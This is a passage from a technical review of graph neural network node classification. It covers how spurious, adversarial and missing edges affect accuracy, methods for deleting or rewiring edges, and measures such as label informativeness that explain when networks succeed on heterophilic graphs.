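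The differences were smaller on amazon-ratings, where the only text was short product titles. Replacing fastText with the better of two language models raised the MLP's accuracy by 3.3 points, GCN-sep's by 0.2 and GAT's by 6.8. GAT's score with fastText varied by 8.5 points between data splits, so its gain is uncertain. Maji and colleagues tuned each combination of network and features separately on a single split, so some of the differences may come from the chosen settings.

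## How much accuracy do spurious edges cost, and does removing them help?

Random errors in a graph's edges usually lower a graph neural network's accuracy by a few points, but edges chosen to do harm can make a GCN get wrong more than half of the predictions it would otherwise get right. Deleting every cross-class edge raises accuracy a lot, but it requires the labels that the network is supposed to predict. Methods that work without those labels are rarely much more accurate than an MLP, and part of their gain over a GCN comes from relying less on neighbours.

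### Adding and deleting edges at one node

In the two-class model from earlier, take a node with eight neighbours, two of them in the other class, and let the noise be as large as the class mean (m = s). Changing two edges has these effects:

| Change | Own-class nodes in the average | Signal-to-noise ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 9 | 1.67 | 4.8% |
| Delete both cross-class edges | 7 of 7 | 2.65 | 0.4% |
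| Add two same-class edges | 9 of 11 | 2.11 | 1.7% |
| Delete two same-class edges | 5 of 7 | 1.13 | 12.8% |
| Add two cross-class edges | 7 of 11 | 0.90 | 18.3% |

Adding cross-class edges does the most damage, because a cross-class neighbour brings in a signal of the opposite sign, whereas deleting a same-class neighbour only removes some of the signal.

### Random changes

When a graph has many classes, most random edges connect nodes from different classes. Two random papers in Cora have about a one-in-six chance of sharing a field, so adding 20% more edges at random would lower edge homophily from 0.81 to about 0.70. Deleting edges at random leaves homophily the same on average, but each node then averages over fewer neighbours.

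Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025), in *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, removed 25% of a test graph's edges and added the same number at random. Their method's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.9% on a version of Cora, from 95.9% to 93.8% on Photo and from 54.8% to 51.4% on the citation graph ogbn-arxiv. The method, described below, gives less weight to suspicious edges, so an unprotected GCN might lose more accuracy.

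Missing edges also reduce accuracy. In *SPGCL* (2026), a GCN scored 76.1% on Cora with 20% of the edges removed at random and 72.3% with 30% removed, which the paper reports as a 9.7% loss. The perturbation bound falls even though accuracy drops, because removing 30% of edges at random also removes about 30% of the cross-class edges, which lowers the bound's edge term by 16%.

Some recent robustness tests measure only the effect of missing edges. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) removes random edges from the test graph but adds none, so it provides little evidence about spurious edges. *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026) tests both removal and addition, changing 10% to 50% of edges after training. Its model, which can shift weight from the graph to a node's own features, still scored 65.0% on CiteSeer after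 half the edges were removed.

### Edges chosen to do harm

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that on homophilic graphs, a change to a target node's edges hurts its prediction only if it reduces homophily, by adding a cross-class edge or removing a same-class one. Their proof covers a two-layer GCN without nonlinearities, in a graph where all nodes have the same share of same-class neighbours. Some changes reduce homophily without changing any prediction.

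In heterophilic graphs, a network can learn that a node's neighbours tend to belong to other classes, so adding a same-class edge can do harm, but only if both nodes have many edges. With five classes and 20 edges at each node, the theorem applies only if less than 12% of a node's neighbours share its class.

To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues used Nettack, an attack that changes edges to make a network misclassify one chosen node. Nettack uses the training labels but has no access to the trained network, so it chooses its changes using a substitute GCN. With one change per node, it found 424 effective changes on Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer. All of them reduced homophily, and 423 added an edge. On two less homophilic graphs, it always linked nodes that the GCN had assigned to different classes, although 35% to 50% of these pairs were actually in the same class.

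A larger test allowed as many changes per target as the node had links. Zhu and colleagues also used Metattack, which tries to lower accuracy on the whole graph, and let it change up to 20% of the edges. They trained each network on the changed graph, with 10% of nodes labelled. The results for Cora were:

| Network | Nettack targets, before | After | All test nodes, before Metattack | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
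| GCN | 82.8% | 18.3% | 83.1% | 32.0% |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2% | 21.7% | 81.8% | 48.3% |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 36.7% | 82.2% | 54.7% |
| H2GCN | 82.8% | 38.9% | 83.9% | 57.8% |
| CPGNN | 81.7% | 47.2% | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| APPNP | 72.2% | 58.3% | 72.9% | 62.6% |
| GNNGuard | 77.2% | 58.3% | 80.2% | 74.2% |
| MLP | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.6% | 64.6% |

Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 51 points, about as much as replacing all of Cora's edges with random ones did in the experiment by Azizpour and colleagues. Yet edge homophily could not have fallen below 0.67, even if every change added a cross-class edge. Homophily is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when an attacker has chosen which edges to change.

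Most of the damage happens during training. When Zhu and colleagues applied Metattack's changes only after training, most networks lost less than 2% of their accuracy. The network evidently learns misleading links between neighbourhoods and labels when it trains on the harmful edges. The perturbation bound covers only changes made after training, because it compares two outputs of a network with the same weights. In this experiment, those changes would raise the bound's edge term by up to 42%.

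On PubMed, Nettack lowered the GCN's accuracy on the targeted nodes from 85.0% to 5.6%, whether it acted before or after training. If a node has four neighbours of its own class and the attack adds four from other classes, its class falls from all five nodes in the average, the node itself included, to five of nine. If one of the original neighbours already belonged to the class that the attack favours, the two classes are nearly tied.

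### Keeping a node's own features separate

Changes to edges can't affect a node's own features, so a network that processes those features separately from the neighbours' features always has some undamaged information. Zhu and colleagues proved that this helps in their simplified model. Suppose a layer gives a node's own features a fixed weight α and divides the rest evenly among its neighbours. If a node with four neighbours gains a fifth, the new neighbour gets a weight of 1/10 when α is 1/2, compared with 1/6 in an ordinary average that includes the node itself.

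In the table, all the networks from GPR-GNN to APPNP have this design, and all were more accurate than the GCN under both attacks. The benefit varies widely, though. GPR-GNN was only 3 points more accurate than the GCN on Nettack's targets, and on CiteSeer it did worse than the GCN under Metattack (35.3% against 49.4%). CPGNN, which also learns how often each pair of classes is linked, was the most accurate under Metattack on Cora, slightly ahead of GNNGuard, a dedicated defence.

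No network in the table matched the MLP on Nettack's targets. GraphSAGE matched it, at 71.7%, when combined with a simplified version of the graph that keeps only its main patterns, but this lowered its accuracy on the same nodes before the attack by 5 points. Keeping a node's own features separate from its neighbours' lets the network ignore bad neighbours, but it still has to learn when to do so.

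### Deleting every cross-class edge

In *Revisiting the role of heterophily in graph representation learning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) used the true labels to delete all cross-class edges. This raised a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 95.1% on Cora, from 59.8% to 87.5% on Wisconsin and from 36.7% to 81.9% on Squirrel.

These scores are an upper limit for methods that delete cross-class edges, because the deletion uses the labels of test nodes. After the deletion, every path stays within one class, so a test node has the same class as any training node it is connected to. In this experiment, 48% of nodes were labelled for training, so a test node with five remaining neighbours would have at least one labelled neighbour of the same class 96% of the time.

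The same leak explains why more averaging didn't reduce accuracy, since averaging can't mix classes that have no links between them. On Cora, a version of SGC with a two-layer classifier scored 95.6% after two rounds of averaging and 96.2% after 50.

Huang and colleagues also tried to delete edges without test labels. They trained a classifier on the edges between labelled nodes to predict, from the difference between two nodes' features, whether an edge crosses classes. The table compares both kinds of deletion for the same version of SGC:

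| Graph | All edges kept | True cross-class edges deleted | Predicted cross-class edges deleted | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.9% | 95.6% | 87.2% | 75.1% |
| CiteSeer | 76.3% | 84.2% | 76.8% | 73.3% |
| Actor | 26.3% | 59.4% | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| Texas | 59.2% | 83.5% | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| Wisconsin | 54.2% | 87.7% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| Chameleon | 61.7% | 87.2% | 60.2% | 46.9% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% | 81.9% | 44.2% | 30.0% |

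On Actor, perfect edge deletion beat the MLP by 25 points, even though linked actors share a class no more often than they would by chance. The advantage almost certainly came from the labels used to choose which edges to delete, and it disappeared when the deletions were predicted instead.

In Texas, by contrast, the network's gain of 24 points comes mainly from ignoring the graph. Only 17 links join pages of the same class, so deleting the rest leaves at least 149 of the 183 pages with no neighbours, and the network then works almost exactly like an MLP. The edge classifier reached a similar result by deleting 98% of the edges in Texas and 92% in Actor.

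On Cora, the classifier deleted only 6% of the edges, although about 19% connect papers from different fields, and accuracy barely changed. The choice of edges still matters, since deleting 6% at random during training lowered a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 84.9%.

Deletion also wastes information if cross-class edges follow a pattern. When Huang and colleagues subtracted the features of predicted cross-class neighbours instead of deleting the edges, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.3% on Actor and from 44.2% to 49.0% on Squirrel.

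### Replacing the graph

Tenorio and colleagues replaced all the original edges without using labels. They linked nodes with similar features or with similar positions in the original graph (structural roles). One method linked each node to its three nearest matches, and the other linked every pair of nodes closer than a threshold distance.

They tested a GCN and a filter network, which has separate weights for a node's own features and for the averages over each number of steps:

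| Edges | Wisconsin, GCN | Wisconsin, filter | Cornell, GCN | Cornell, filter | Cora, GCN | Cora, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.2% | 81.4% | 36.3% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Similar features, threshold | 81.5% | 84.2% | 61.6% | 72.9% | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| Similar features, three nearest | 72.9% | 79.2% | 69.7% | 65.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Similar roles, threshold | 76.0% | 84.2% | 56.3% | 74.7% | 59.3% | 74.6% |
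| Similar roles, three nearest | 60.0% | 83.5% | 49.7% | 65.8% | 49.3% | 73.5% |

The best new graph raised the GCN's accuracy on Wisconsin by 37 points. Tenorio and colleagues attribute such gains to higher homophily. Linking each node to its three nearest neighbors gives a homophily of 0.57 when neighbors are chosen by features and 0.46 when they are chosen by roles, compared with 0.18 for the hyperlinks.

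But the filter network scored 81.4% with the original hyperlinks, almost the same as the GCN with the best new graph. MLPs reached 83% to 84% on Wisconsin in two other studies. Most of the GCN's gain could therefore come from no longer mixing a page's features with those of unsuitable neighbours. The filter network can already avoid this mixing, and the best new graph improved its accuracy by only 3 points. On Cornell, no graph brought either network up to the 79% to 80% that MLPs scored elsewhere.

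The threshold method may improve accuracy by leaving many nodes without neighbours, so that the GCN processes those nodes as an MLP would. This would explain why the threshold graph for roles beat the three-nearest graph by 16 points on Wisconsin, although both use the same similarity measure.

The results on Actor also fit this explanation. Tenorio and colleagues tried six kinds of similarity, and the GCN's accuracy was between 34.3% and 35.9% with every threshold graph, close to the 34.8% that Huang and colleagues reported for an MLP. Linking each node to its three nearest by features or roles gave only 29% to 30%, and homophily stayed near the original 0.22. Counting the isolated nodes in each threshold graph would settle whether the explanation is right, but Tenorio and colleagues measured homophily and cross-class edges only for the three-nearest graphs.

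On Cora, all four new graphs in the table gave lower accuracy than the citation graph. The filter network scored 73% to 76% with them, about the same as an MLP. Citations evidently contain information that similar words and similar positions in the graph don't replace.

These results also test the edge term of the bound. Linking Wisconsin's pages by role left ‖Δ‖/N at 0.081 but raised the GCN's accuracy by 16 points. On Cora, the three-nearest-neighbor graphs built from features and from roles have nearly the same ‖Δ‖/N, 0.026 and 0.027, but the GCN scored 74.5% with one and 49.3% with the other. The number of cross-class edges doesn't determine how useful the remaining edges are.

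### Combining several graphs

No single new graph was best in every case, so Tenorio and colleagues built the structure-guided graph neural network (SG-GNN). It processes the features separately on the original graph and on several new ones, gives each result a learned weight, and passes the weighted results to an MLP. The weights can differ between nodes because the best graph for one node may be a poor one for another.

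The best of six SG-GNN variants had the highest accuracy on 10 of 11 datasets. On Texas, Wisconsin, Cornell, Actor and CiteSeer, it led the best competing method by only 0.4 to 1.7 points, and picking the best of six variants makes such small leads less convincing. The lead was larger on the three air traffic graphs, at 3 to 8 points. Classes in those graphs reflect how busy an airport is, so linking airports with similar numbers of connections is a natural choice.

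The largest gains came on Chameleon, where SG-GNN scored 74.2% and the next best method 65.3%, and on Squirrel, where the scores were 69.6% and 48.2%. Both datasets contain the duplicate articles described earlier, which share the same links and class. The duplicates therefore have very similar structural roles, so the new graphs probably link many of them to one another. Those links would raise homophily and accuracy even if structural roles didn't help classify other articles, so the comparison needs repeating on the filtered datasets.

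Tenorio and colleagues also proved that using more graphs makes it likelier that at least one has no cross-class edges. For R independent graphs with N nodes and C equal classes, the probability is at least

1 − (1 − (1 − q)^(N²(C − 1)/(2C)))ᴿ

where q is the largest chance of an edge between any two nodes of different classes. With Texas's size and its lowest measured q, 0.0073, this guarantees a probability of only about 10⁻⁴³ for a single graph. A handful of extra graphs makes no practical difference, so the result can't explain SG-GNN's accuracy. The learned weights are a more plausible reason, since they let the network use graphs that are only partly homophilic.

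### Cleaning the graph and features together

*Joint Graph Rewiring and Feature Denoising via Spectral Resonance* (2024) presents joint denoising and rewiring (JDR), which uses the graph and the features to correct each other. JDR finds the main patterns in each, which are the leading eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix and the corresponding vectors for the feature matrix. It then moves each pattern in the graph towards the most similar one in the features, and vice versa. After several rounds, it builds a new weighted graph from the adjusted patterns and keeps only the strongest links at each node. The user chooses the size of the adjustments based on accuracy on validation nodes, so JDR needs some labels but none from the test set.

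On artificial graphs whose edges carried little information about the classes, an MLP beat both a GCN and GPR-GNN. After JDR, both graph networks beat the MLP. When only the features are informative, JDR replaces the graph's main pattern with that of the features, so the result resembles the feature-based graphs of Tenorio and colleagues. JDR also helped on real graphs, and it beat three methods that rewire a graph without using the features. GPR-GNN, which learns how much weight to give each distance, gained less than the GCN, just as the filter network gained less from new graphs.

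*Joint Graph Rewiring and Feature Denoising via Spectral Resonance* argues that missing and spurious links are a bigger problem in real graphs than the bottlenecks that other rewiring methods target. In a citation graph, for example, authors may overlook relevant work or cite papers just for show. Such errors surely exist, but better accuracy after rewiring doesn't show that JDR, the paper's method, corrected them. JDR could have raised accuracy by removing genuine citations between fields and linking papers that merely use similar words.

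### Changing homophily after training

GrapHoST, a method from Jiang and colleagues, edits the test graph and leaves the trained network unchanged. It trains a second network on the training graph to predict whether an edge joins nodes of the same class. On a homophilic test graph, GrapHoST gives likely cross-class edges less weight and deletes those most likely to be cross-class. On a heterophilic graph, it does the same to likely same-class edges.

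The two cases are treated differently because, in the two-class model, the classes become easier to separate as h, the own-class share of the average, moves further from one half in either direction. However, h has to stay on the same side of one half because the network was trained with the classes in a certain order. Jiang and colleagues proved that, in random graphs of this kind, moving h further from one half on the same side lowers the error of a fixed classifier.

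The test graphs differed from the training graphs, for example in their dates or through artificial changes to the features. GrapHoST raised a GCN's accuracy from 50.1% to 54.8% on ogbn-arxiv and from 72.3% to 81.2% on Chameleon. On Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin transactions, it raised edge homophily from 0.69 to 0.90 and the F1 score from 52.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of edges at random lowered the F1 score on Elliptic to 50.4% and accuracy on ogbn-arxiv to 46.5%, so the gains depended on which edges were deleted.

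The change in homophily doesn't explain all of the gains. On Cora, homophily rose by only 0.01, but accuracy rose from 92.6% to 96.1%. The new edge weights probably contributed, and edge homophily doesn't reflect them because it counts every edge equally. This version of Cora has ten classes and a homophily of 0.67, so its results aren't comparable with those for the standard dataset.

On heterophilic graphs, the accuracy gains may come from nodes having fewer neighbours as well as from a larger share of those neighbours being in other classes. Homophily on Chameleon fell only from 0.22 to 0.18, and accuracy on heterophilic graphs kept rising or levelled off as GrapHoST deleted more edges, up to 90% of them. On homophilic graphs such as ogbn-arxiv, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

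## When does a graph neural network do well although neighbours differ in class?

A graph neural network can do well on a heterophilic graph if nodes of the same class have similar mixes of neighbours and different classes have different mixes. In experiments that control homophily, accuracy is often lowest near the level of homophily that random wiring would give, and rises again as homophily approaches zero. Many accounts leave this out, including a recent survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), which depicts a standard network's accuracy as falling steadily as homophily decreases.

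### When the average changes sign

In the two-class model from earlier, suppose each node has eight neighbours and the noise is as large as the class mean (m = s). If all eight neighbours belong to the other class, only the node itself shares its class, so h = 1/9. The average then has mean −0.78m, compared with +0.78m at h = 8/9. The noise is the same, so both cases have a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.33 and an error of 1.0%.

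A fixed rule that assigned positive averages to the positive class would be wrong 99% of the time. But the labelled nodes' averages have changed sign too, so training produces a negative weight that reverses the rule.

However, the classifier must apply the same rule to every node. If half of the nodes in each class have h = 8/9 and the other half have h = 1/9, then half of the averages within each class centre on +0.78m and half on −0.78m. Both classes have the same distribution of averages, so a classifier that uses only the averages can do no better than guess.

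Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, derived a condition for averaging to help in two-class random graphs. If p and q are the probabilities of an edge within and between classes, a node benefits when its degree is greater than

((p + q)/(p − q))²

Swapping p and q doesn't change this threshold. It is 1.56 when one probability is nine times the other, so two neighbours are enough at an edge homophily of either 0.9 or 0.1.

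This derivation leaves out self-loops, which break the symmetry. With a self-loop, a node whose only neighbour is in the other class has an expected average of (m − m)/2 = 0, so averaging erases the signal. At an edge homophily of 0.1, a node with a self-loop needs about five neighbours instead of two to benefit from averaging.

### Adding cross-class edges to Cora

Ma and colleagues tested the idea by adding cross-class edges to Cora. They arranged its seven fields in a ring. For each new edge, they picked a random paper, then one of the two fields next to its own, then a random paper in that field.

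As added edges lowered edge homophily from 0.81, a GCN's accuracy first dropped and then recovered. It reached 86% at a homophily of 0.25, higher than on the original graph, and approached 100% with more added edges. The first new edges blurred the original pattern, in which papers mostly cite others in their own field, and later ones replaced it with the ring.

Ma and colleagues then made some of the new edges link papers to random papers in other fields. As edges were added, accuracy on Cora still fell and then rose when 40% of them were random, but only fell when all of them were. Graphs with the same homophily could therefore give very different accuracy.

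The experiment gave similar results on CiteSeer and Squirrel. Homophily on Squirrel was already low and fell only from 0.22 to 0.17, while accuracy dropped and then recovered, so the change in homophily can hardly explain the change in accuracy.

But the new edges depend on the true classes of the test nodes. Lowering Cora's homophily to 0.25 takes about 12,000 new edges, or nine per paper, and these connect each paper to two fields that identify its own. The experiment shows that a GCN can use such a pattern, but gives no evidence that real graphs contain one.

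### Label informativeness

Label informativeness is the share of the uncertainty about a node's class that knowing one neighbour's class removes. Platonov and colleagues define it using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a random edge end belongs to class c with probability p_c, the entropy of its class y is

H(y) = −Σ p_c log p_c

Let y′ be the class at the other end of the edge, and H(y | y′) the average entropy of y that remains once y′ is known. Then

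LI = (H(y) − H(y | y′))/H(y)

With four equal classes and logarithms to base 2, H(y) is 2 bits. Four ways of wiring such a graph give these values:

| Edges | Entropy left | Label informativeness | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each class only | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Classes paired off, each linking only to its partner | 0 bits | 1 | −0.33 |
| Each class linking evenly to the other three | 1.58 bits | 0.21 | −0.33 |
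| Random | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |

The two middle graphs have no same-class edges, so no homophily measure in this report distinguishes them. In the paired graph, one neighbour's class determines the node's class. In the mixed graph, one neighbour's class only rules out one class and leaves the other three equally likely, so LI is 1 − log 3/log 4 = 0.21.

The modified versions of Cora differ in the same way. At a homophily of 0.25, LI would be about 0.35 with the ring and 0.02 with random cross-class edges if Cora's fields were equal in size and its original cross-field citations followed no pattern.

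Platonov and colleagues compared LI and adjusted homophily as predictors of accuracy. They generated random graphs with four classes and about ten neighbours per node, using features from Cora, and ran over 20,000 experiments for each type of network. They also trained networks on the graphs of Ma and colleagues. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy, where 1 means that accuracy always rises with the measure:

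| Graphs | Network | Label informativeness | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | GCN | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Random graphs | GraphSAGE | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Modified Cora | GCN | 0.72 | −0.31 |
| Modified Cora | GraphSAGE | 0.78 | −0.24 |
| Modified CiteSeer | GCN | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| Modified CiteSeer | GraphSAGE | 0.51 | −0.54 |

LI is clearly the better guide on the random graphs and on Cora. Homophily can still matter despite its low correlations, because a rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. It can be near zero when accuracy is high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle. Perfect homophily always gives an LI of 1.

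LI also uses only one neighbour at a time. Suppose nodes in class A have either two red neighbours or two blue ones, while nodes in class B have one of each. Telling A from B then requires looking at both neighbours together. Platonov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that LI doesn't use the features.

### Measuring the whole neighbourhood

In *On Local Aggregation in Heterophilic Graphs*, Mostafa, Nassar and Majumdar (2021) proposed neighbourhood information content (NIC), a measure that accounts for the number of neighbours. NIC is a lower bound on the information that a node's neighbours together give about its class, assuming that the chance of an edge depends only on the two nodes' classes.

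For two equal classes, where every node has d neighbours and a share r of them belong to its own class on average, the formula simplifies to

NIC = −ln[(1 + (2√(r(1 − r)))ᵈ)/2]

The result is 0 at r = 1/2, where neighbours give no information about a node's class. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, at r = 0 and r = 1. At r = 1/4, it is 0.07 with one neighbour and 0.48 with ten, because the weak evidence from each neighbour adds up. LI is the same with one neighbour as with ten.

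The number of neighbours probably also explains why the GCN did so well on the modified Cora. The ring's estimated LI of 0.35 is lower than the 0.59 that Platonov and colleagues calculated for the original graph, but the average paper has 13 neighbours instead of four.

On artificial graphs with 10,000 nodes, NIC had a correlation of 0.95 with GCN accuracy for both two and four classes. Edge homophily had a correlation of 0.79 with four classes and 0 with two, where accuracy was equally high at both extremes of homophily. With four classes, the GCN did worse than an MLP only when homophily was between about 0.2 and 0.4.

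*AGS-GNN* (Das, Ferdous and colleagues, 2024) found a similar low point. The experiment kept the features and classes of Squirrel and Chameleon but generated new edges at different levels of homophily. F1 scores were lowest near a homophily of 0.25, not at 0. This low point is close to the 0.2 that random wiring between five equal classes would give.

NIC is less reliable on real graphs. Mostafa and colleagues calculated an NIC of 0.25 for both Squirrel and Cornell, but the GCN beat the MLP by 22 points on Squirrel and trailed it by 31 on Cornell. Squirrel's duplicate articles may explain the difference.

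### How common are favourable patterns?

Platonov and colleagues found that label informativeness is close to 0 in most heterophilic benchmarks, including Actor (0.00), questions (0.00) and wiki (0.06). If these graphs are typical, the patterns that Ma and colleagues created are rare.

Ma and colleagues' results on real graphs don't contradict this. Their tuned GCN beat an MLP by 20 points on Chameleon and 23 on Squirrel, and beat several networks designed for heterophily. But both graphs contain the duplicates, and removing them eliminates the GCN's advantage over an MLP on Squirrel. On Actor, Cornell, Wisconsin and Texas, the MLP did better than the GCN.

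Manir and Oates describe Chameleon and Squirrel as label-informative. Changing the edges raised their network's accuracy from 48.1% to 64.5% on Chameleon and from 32.1% to 55.3% on Squirrel. But their method can add links between nodes with similar positions in the graph. Duplicate articles have the same links and so nearly the same position, which means these gains may also come from the duplicates.

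Roman-empire is a better example. Its LI is 0.11 despite an adjusted homophily of −0.05. Even a small amount of information per neighbour can help a lot, since an average word has about three neighbours and the best networks in the earlier comparison beat an MLP by 30 points with fixed word vectors.

There are few heterophilic benchmarks, so they provide little evidence of how common such patterns are elsewhere. Platonov and colleagues mention dating networks, where edges often join people of opposite genders. With only two classes, very low homophily is always informative, because a node usually belongs to the opposite class from its neighbours.

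Informative edges are still not enough if the features already contain the same information. Manir and Oates express this as a condition on the labels Y, the edges E and the features X:

I(Y; E | X) > 0

The left side is the information that the edges give about the labels once the features are known. The best possible predictor can gain from the graph if this information is positive, but not if it is zero. Even when it is positive, a particular GCN may lose accuracy by averaging badly. The condition fits the earlier finding that better word vectors reduced the graph's benefit on roman-empire.

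### A bound in which same-class edges are errors

The perturbation bound counts every cross-class edge as an error, but Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra also prove a version for heterophilic labels. In that version, each class c has a partner class φ(c), and the ideal graph keeps only edges from a class to its partner. If no class is its own partner, Δ contains all same-class edges and any cross-class edges that don't lead to the partner.

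The network has no self-loops, so each layer replaces a node's vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors. The bound is

‖Z* − Z‖ ≤ (τω)ᴸ [(L − 1)(1 + √N) ‖Δ‖ ‖X‖ + Q]

Q replaces the pairwise term P. It compares the weight that the network gives each neighbour with an even average over the partner class, and multiplies the difference by the length of the neighbour's feature vector:

Q = Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j |Y_ic Y_jφ(c)/p_φ(c) − A_ij/d_i| · ‖X_j‖

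For example, the four nodes from the earlier path have features 1.2 and 0.8 for red and −0.9 and −1.1 for blue. Suppose each red node is instead linked to both blue nodes, and there are no other edges. With all weights equal to 1 and no nonlinearity, the first layer gives both red nodes −1 and both blue nodes 1. The second layer swaps these values, so the output is exactly 1 for red and −1 for blue.

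Red and blue are partners, so every edge belongs to the ideal graph and ‖Δ‖ is 0. If each pair of nodes counts once, as in the correction to P, Q is also 0. The bound and the true distance are both 0. Adding an edge between the two red nodes raises the true distance to 1.13 and the bound to 9.9, but all four predictions stay correct.

Navarro and colleagues' original theorem applies to a GCN with self-loops. For the same graph with only red–blue edges, the theorem treats all four edges as errors and gives a bound of 23.1, again counting each pair once. The GCN's actual outputs are 0.13 and 0.09 for the red nodes and −0.10 and −0.12 for the blue nodes, so a threshold at 0 still classifies every node correctly.

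The original bound therefore measures the distance from one way of separating the classes. A large distance may only mean that the network separates them in another way. Whether an edge counts as an error depends on the ideal graph that the theorem assumes.

The new version is just as narrow. Each class in Ma and colleagues' ring links to two others, so at least half of each paper's new links would count as errors, whichever partner is chosen for each class. The GCN's accuracy still approached 100%.

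A second bound from Navarro and colleagues applies to networks that weight each distance separately. It contains the sum Σ a_k b_k, where a_k limits how far averaging over k steps departs from the ideal and b_k is the network's weight for that distance. If classes are paired so that nodes link only to the partner class, every two-step path leads back to the node's own class. A network can then give no weight to direct neighbours and average over nodes two steps away.

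### Separate weights for a node's own features

A GCN uses the same weight matrix for a node and its neighbours, so it can't reverse the neighbours' contribution without also reversing the node's own. GraphSAGE uses two matrices:

H′ = σ(H W₁ + M H W₂)

Here H holds the nodes' current vectors, and M averages over the neighbours without the node itself. In the two-class model, a network of this kind can add the neighbours' average, subtract it or ignore it. With eight neighbours, m = s and the best choice of weights, the errors are:

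| Neighbours in the node's class | GCN | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 36.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 4.2% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Using separate weights for a node's own features and its neighbours' features makes the error symmetric again. The error is highest when half the neighbours share the node's class, but the network then ignores the neighbours and does as well as an MLP.

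Mostafa and colleagues found much the same on artificial graphs with features from real products. H2GCN also separates a node's own features, and it uses neighbours two steps away as well. The table gives accuracy for its two-layer version:

| Edge homophily | MLP | GCN | H2GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 85% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 60% | 81% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 70% | 87% | 87% |
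| 0.6 | 67% | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GraphSAGE matched or beat H2GCN at every level shown, so the two-step neighbours added nothing on these graphs.

Other designs combine the same information in more ways. ACM-GCN has one channel that averages over neighbours, one that takes the difference between a node and its neighbours, and one that keeps the node's own features. In *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks*, networks built this way had the best results on 8 of 10 datasets, but these included the original Chameleon and Squirrel.

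Giving a node's own features separate weights helps only if those features are useful, and the benefit varies widely on real graphs. In *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024), GraphSAGE scored 66% on roman-empire and a GCN scored 36%. On a Flickr graph with a homophily of 0.24, GraphSAGE scored 92% and the GCN 69%. But both scored 41% on the filtered Chameleon, and the GCN led by 2 points on the filtered Squirrel.

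### Tuned standard networks

In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) tuned a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE on 18 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the number of layers, from 1 to 10, the width, the dropout rate, and whether to use normalisation and residual connections. On 17 of the datasets, at least one of the three networks matched or beat recent graph transformers, which let distant nodes exchange information directly. On the six heterophilic graphs, the comparison also included five networks designed for heterophily, and a standard network came first on five of the six.

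The tuned GCN is not always the plain GCN of the earlier theory. With a residual connection, a layer computes

H′ = σ(S H W + H W_r)

The matrix W_r gives a node's own vector separate weights, much as in GraphSAGE. Luo and colleagues found that residual connections helped most on heterophilic graphs, which supports this design more than it supports plain averaging.

The position of the residual connection may matter too. Maji and colleagues added one to their GCN only from the second layer onward, after the first layer had mixed each word's vector with its neighbours'. This may help explain why their GCN scored 18 points below GCN-sep on roman-empire with fixed word vectors.

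Luo and colleagues retrained the graph transformers with the same search over settings as the standard networks, but took most results for the heterophily networks from earlier papers. Some of the standard networks' lead over the heterophily networks may therefore reflect more thorough tuning.

Specialised designs may still have an advantage. *Beyond Fixed Depth* (2025) proposes a network that adapts its depth, and reports significantly higher accuracy than existing networks on both homophilic and heterophilic graphs. Comparing this network with residual GCNs and GraphSAGE, all tuned equally thoroughly, would show how much of that gain comes from adapting the depth.
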